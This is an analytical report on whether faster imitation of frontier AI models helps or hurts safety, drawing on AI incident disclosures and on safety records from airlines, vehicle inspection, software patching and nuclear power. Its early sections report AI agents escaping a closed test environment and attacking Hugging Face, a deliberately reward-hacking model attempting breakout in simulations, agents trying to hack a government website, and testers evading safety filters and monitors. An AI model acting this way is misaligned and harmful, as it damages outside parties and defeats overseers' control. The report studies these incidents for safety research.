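| Some tasks may have had no solution | A request that outside testers check whether tasks are solvable |

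Anthropic says it learned from OpenAI's disclosure that it needed to harden the test environment itself. Anthropic's own incidents may have contributed as much as the disclosure did to the other two changes.

Anthropic also used details of the Hugging Face attack in research. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the attack. The model tried to break out and attack simulated outside companies. Several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. This supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much worse behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has since added a hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, after finding that its earlier audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

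This is strong evidence that shared knowledge can make frontier systems safer, but nobody had to copy a model. Anthropic could use OpenAI's report because it had built similar agents and was running similar tests. It disclosed its own incidents nine days after OpenAI's admission, while a follower would have needed months to build a system capable of the same attack. Leaders will usually be the first to encounter failures that appear as soon as a capability exists, so followers are more likely to help with failures that are rare or slow to appear.

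The published evidence also had gaps. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Anthropic thinks its own instructions contributed to what its models did, since they wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. Without OpenAI's instructions, other developers can't tell whether it made a similar mistake. Hugging Face's report on the attack was more technical than OpenAI's and included lines of code.

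### What outsiders can learn about followers' models

Followers could share evidence of this kind too. Some of what the public knows about their models comes from outside testers, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's tests of 13 models built by others. Eight of the models came from Chinese developers, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, and five from American ones.

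Some of the results could be useful to a leader. Liu and colleagues found that a model can become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1 to 5 percent of its training data is flawed. They also found that reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up from experience. A leader can repeat both experiments on its own models without revealing how it builds them.

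But an outside laboratory can't report what happened inside Moonshot while it trained or tested a model. Only a developer can disclose as much as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report, which ran to 186 pages and described an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A follower that published a comparable account of its failures could teach leaders things that more outside tests wouldn't.

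The Shanghai results also show how quickly evidence goes out of date. In the laboratory's tests, which finished at the end of January 2026, the models solved easy and moderately hard hacking tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a first mistake. By late May, agents running on OpenAI's newest internal models had found a way onto the internet from a closed environment, and in July they kept up an attack for days. A leader that had based the security of its test environments on the January results would have made them far too weak.

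### What a copied model leaves out

Faster imitation would make followers' evidence more recent, but it wouldn't reveal much about models that leaders keep to themselves, because followers can't distil a model they can't query. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so the public couldn't have studied it however quickly followers copied OpenAI's products.

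Leaders may also use these models with weaker safeguards. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that developers have often not applied safeguards to internal models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what they should disclose about the models. They suggest reporting what the models do, how long they work without human direction, and whether anyone has tried to fool the systems that monitor them.

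Until developers report such things, outsiders may learn of a problem only when an internal model affects someone else. In September 2026, the research laboratory Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

A copied model also lacks the safeguards around the original service, so tests of the copy can't show how much those safeguards help. When OpenAI repeated some of its hacking tests with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

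Tests also can't show whether a developer has turned its safeguards on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026, that became public through Anthropic's own risk report. The filters might have done very well in tests during those months without protecting the conversations they didn't cover.

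### Auditing and direct sharing

An auditor inside the company could study the current system, including its safeguards and internal uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent experts secure access to models' internals, training records and staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest, which it recommends for all frontier developers, matches the best current practice. It calls for the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them rely less on companies' own statements. The top two levels, where auditors could increasingly guard against deception by the company, aren't yet feasible.

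Even current practice has produced findings that leaders used. Anthropic and OpenAI let the British and American governments' AI testers examine their filters. The testers found ways around them, such as writing messages in code, and the companies then strengthened the filters. Anthropic says this work materially improved its systems' security. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Outsiders' discoveries reach leaders' systems much more directly through this kind of testing than through work on steering vectors in small open models.

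The drawback is that auditors depend on the company they are checking. OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood could investigate, excluded its plans for fixing the problem, and could remove private information from their report. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. But METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text.

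Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 very long transcripts. This was too much to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. More people can study an open model, and for much longer.

Outside evaluation in general has similar problems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. In September 2026, six large technology companies promised the White House that they would work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the promise is voluntary. In November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the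 testing still took place inside the companies.

An audit also helps only one developer unless someone shares the result. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or other trusted parties. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigators. An auditor that worked with several developers could warn them all about a type of failure without explaining how anyone's model works. This seems possible, because Anthropic learned a lot from the Hugging Face reports even though OpenAI had held back commercial secrets.

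If developers shared incidents routinely and gave auditors enough access, the extra evidence from faster imitation would be worth much less. Followers' open models would still have one advantage, because outsiders can study them without a leader's permission. Konwinski wants to protect that independence with a public research commons that has enough computing power to work at the frontier. It could test ideas that companies overlook, but other developers could also copy any strong models it published.

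## Other industries: competition, copying and safety in the record

The leading AI companies have competed for only a few years, while airlines, garages, software vendors and nuclear operators have much longer records. Few of those records measure copying directly, but they show how safety changed when firms earned less, faced more rivals or learned from one another's failures.

### Airline profits and accidents

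The investment effect usually starts with lost income. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, which is the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the earlier year's margin avoids mistaking the cost of an accident for its cause. In simplified form, her main result is

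$$\text{expected accidents} = \text{flights}\times e^{\,a\,-\,0.969m},$$

where $m$ is the margin and $a$ covers everything else in the model, such as the year, the length of the flights and the airline's experience. When the margin falls by 7.6 percentage points, a typical variation in the data, the accident rate rises by about 7 percent. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is the difference between 3.17 and 3.42 accidents per million flights.

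The estimate falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. Good managers, who might produce both high profits and safe flights, therefore probably don't explain the whole link.

The effect also differs greatly between airlines, which the average doesn't show. The table uses Rose's estimates to show the effect of the same fall in margin for each size of airline, with the range across three versions of her model.

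| Flights per year | Change in accident rate |
|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | +17% to +23% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | +3% to +15% |
| Over 225,000 | −1% to +5% |

Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines, but there were only six of them, and in one version of the model the margin of error runs from 14 percent fewer accidents to 16 percent more. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. The leading AI developers can also raise a lot of money, but no regulator inspects them the way the FAA inspects airlines.

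Profits can fall for reasons besides competition. A more direct test came after 1978, when the United States ended its economic regulation of airlines. Rose recalls in a review that some people feared the good safety record of American jets had depended on that regulation. Her 1990 data show no rise in accident risk after the change. But the FAA kept enforcing its safety rules, so the result applies to competition between firms that a safety regulator already supervises.

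The relationship between profit and safety may not be linear either. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target, and about 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profit deviated from the target in either direction. Trimming safety spending can make up a small shortfall in profit but not a large one. If AI developers behave similarly, they would be most tempted to cut testing when a few weeks decide who releases first, which would happen more often with a closer follower.

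### Inspectors who compete for customers

Customers usually reward quality, but most drivers want an emissions test that their car will pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete on price. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and the garage could lose that driver's repair business too.

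Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for area and for the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly nine more passes per 10,000 cars. About 700 cars in every 10,000 failed.

The effect is small, but the details suggest that it comes from cheating. A mechanic can erase a fault from a car's computer, which leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. The test allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model year 2000 or earlier but only one for newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by a quarter of a percentage point and had no effect on the newer ones. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when there were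 more garages nearby.

New garages reacted to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead a "race to the bottom". But a new garage with no rivals nearby was almost one percentage point stricter than an established one. By the same estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals nearby, and the average garage had fewer than two.

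Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses over 15 million inspections to follow the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor arrived. The pass rate at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, it rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so firms rejected half as many polluting vehicles as before. Fine-particle pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20 percent.

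Most of the change came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where many garages already had rivals. When Barahona and colleagues apply the New York method to Santiago, which also has several competing firms, they find almost no effect. These results suggest that imitation would do most harm when it gives a lone leader its first close rival. At the AI frontier, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are already close rivals, so a follower that catches up faster may change their behaviour much less than a first rival would.

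Pass rates in Chile also started to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened, probably because firms wanted a reputation for easy passes. An AI leader could likewise cut its precautions as soon as it expects faster imitation. Researchers who compared its behaviour just before and just after a follower caught up would then miss part of the effect.

The results apply most directly to the organisations that evaluate AI systems. If developers can choose among competing evaluators, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single inspection firm, or assigning drivers to stations and making them pay to switch. A regulator could assign evaluators to AI developers in the same way.

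Manufacturers sometimes cheat on tests of their own products. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that links fierce competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran.

### Repairing software after release

Competition seems to have better effects on software repairs. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) measured how long each vendor took to release a repair for flaws that several vendors' products shared. Vendors were faster when direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when the flaw affected companies in other markets.

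The most likely explanation for the second result is that a repair reveals the flaw. Once one company publishes its repair, attackers can study it and attack the products of companies that haven't repaired theirs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* also finds that vendors release repairs sooner when someone publishes the flaw. The threat of losing customers can't explain the second result, because the companies sell different products.

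Copying could put the same kind of pressure on an AI leader. A copied model is likely to share some of the original's weaknesses. If a follower or an outside researcher reveals one of them, the leader has a reason to fix it quickly, even if the follower doesn't cooperate with the leader.

It is less clear whether rivalry itself speeds up repairs. In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) studied web browsers, which are free to use and earn money from advertising. Vendors repaired flaws faster when fewer companies shared the market, although the effect was smaller when one vendor was very dominant.

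Fast repairs can also replace care before release. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models vendors that can sell a flawed product and repair it afterwards. A monopolist releases later, with fewer flaws. When two vendors compete, the one with the more valuable product releases it earlier, with more flaws, and spends more on repairs. Customers can be better off because they get the product sooner. In AI, releasing early and repairing later would be reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong, but a bad way to handle a model that can break out of its test environment. Nobody can repair every copy of a model whose weights are already public.

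### Boeing under pressure from Airbus

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to competition. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or modify the 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and the FAA could certify the result as a version of the existing plane, which would spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators.

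The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. On both flights the software reacted to faulty sensor data, and the pilots couldn't override it.

Pressure from Airbus explains why Boeing was in a hurry, but not why nobody stopped the single-sensor design. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled engineers who raised concerns about certification. Boeing was also responding to a rival's new product rather than a copy of its own, so the case is evidence about competition in general more than about imitation.

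Organisations can also face such pressure without anyone copying them. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA had come to expect engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues attribute this partly to a launch schedule that had slipped several times. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that these cases can't show how often such pressure ends in disaster.

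### Learning from other companies' accidents

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied whether earlier accidents and incidents helped American airlines avoid later ones. Specialised airlines improved more when their past problems had varied causes, perhaps because it was harder to blame the pilot each time and stop investigating. Airlines with broader operations learned more from other airlines' experience.

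An airline will probably do better after an unusually bad year even if it learns nothing, so some of the apparent learning could be chance. Chance wouldn't easily explain why varied causes were more useful than similar ones. This result supports the idea that a leader learns more from several different followers than from several copies of one model. If large AI developers are like the broader airlines, they may also have a lot to gain from other companies' failures.

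Airlines can learn from one another partly because the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry, investigates accidents and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, along with an anonymous, no-fault incident reporting system like aviation's.

The nuclear industry shows what can happen without such a system. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 began when a relief valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made a similar mistake before they noticed the valve. The operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning, even though a near copy of their plant had produced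 the evidence they needed.

Later that year, the country's nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, rates them and circulates reports of problems. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant, so each operator had a reason to want the worst-run plants to improve. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. The government's regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much the institute contributed.

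These operators risked little by sharing information, because most sold electricity in separate regions and wouldn't lose customers to a plant that learned from them. An AI developer that explains a failure in detail, however, may be helping a direct competitor.

### The cost of going first

The first company to develop a new kind of medical device pays for evidence that its followers then use. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company with a new kind of high-risk device waited roughly seven months longer for American regulators' approval than later companies did, or about a third longer. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and approval became faster once the regulator had published guidelines for judging that kind of device. So the first company waited longer partly because the regulator was still learning what to look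 for.

These figures imply that approval took about 28 months for the first company and 21 for a follower. A follower that applied a year after the leader would therefore reach the market only five months after it, because the leader's evidence would have shortened the follower's approval.

Stern also found that small companies were less likely to go first, which fits the idea that going first is expensive. A company may prefer to wait for a rival to persuade the regulator, much as firms in the learning models wait for others to run expensive trials. But the study measures approval times and doesn't show whether the devices became safer.

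The result about guidelines suggests a way to reduce an AI leader's costs without hiding its evidence. If government testers publish methods for judging a dangerous capability before any developer reaches it, the first developer doesn't have to invent all of them. In the device market, though, followers have to pass the regulator's tests too. Where the law doesn't require approval before release, an AI follower can copy the capability and skip the tests, which puts a leader that does them properly at an even greater disadvantage.

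### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Competition is more likely to improve safety when customers can see failures and suffer from them. But even in aviation, where crashes are widely reported, Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. Who suffers also seems to matter. In Chile, competition made vehicle inspection stations more lenient about mechanical safety as well as emissions, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that even when a car passed, its driver learned about faults during the inspection and later repaired them or drove more carefully. The data could also have missed a small effect, because accidents have many other causes.

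Drivers have a stronger reason to demand good brakes than clean exhaust, because exhaust mostly harms other people. Similarly, AI customers have a strong reason to demand something better than a coding assistant that deletes files, but less reason to care whether the model would also help a stranger plan an attack. People using ChatGPT had no reason to notice when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

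Compulsory reporting helped in aviation because accidents are hard to hide. Less serious incidents are easier to hide. In Rose's data, international flights had an accident rate about a third higher than domestic flights, but only 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents as she would have expected from similar domestic flights. She thinks at least part of this difference came from airlines not reporting incidents abroad, where the FAA was less likely to find out.

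Failures inside an AI company are at least as easy to hide. The risk summaries that California requires help other developers only if someone passes on the details. A reporting rule also needs inspectors who can find what a company left out, because otherwise the most honest developer may appear to have the worst record.

A shared reputation could give AI developers the same reason to cooperate that nuclear operators had. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. He proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they jointly own. The insurer would pay for any member's disaster, so it would have a reason to inspect them all. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the nuclear industry's experience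 supports his general point.

Faster imitation would make such a group harder to run. An American nuclear operator needed a licence and expensive equipment, so the others knew who it was and could put pressure on it. A developer in another country can refuse to join an American group, and someone who downloads a model's weights may be impossible to identify. An accident that either caused could still damage the leaders' reputation, so the leaders would have a reason to share safety methods with followers they can't control, even if they kept everything else secret.

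### Failures that an industry can survive

These industries could learn from their failures because they survived many of them. Rose's data include about 980 accidents, around 120 of them fatal, and that was barely enough to detect the link between accidents and profit. No one can collect a similar record of AI catastrophes. Suppose the chance of one is 1 percent a year and faster imitation doubles it. Detecting that change reliably from catastrophes alone would take more than 2,000 years of records at each of the two risk levels.

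Researchers therefore have to learn from less serious failures with similar causes. Airlines in the 1980s reported about 29 incidents for every accident, which gave investigators many chances to find a problem before it killed anyone. The Hugging Face attack was a warning of that kind for AI. But some catastrophes may come without a warning. Someone using a model to develop a biological weapon could fail many times in private, and others might not notice that society's defences had failed until the catastrophe happened.

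Airlines may also fly the same aircraft model for decades, so a lesson from one crash can prevent many others. Even so, the second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first. OpenAI, the leader, released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a five-month investigation of the earlier model would have ended after OpenAI had replaced it.
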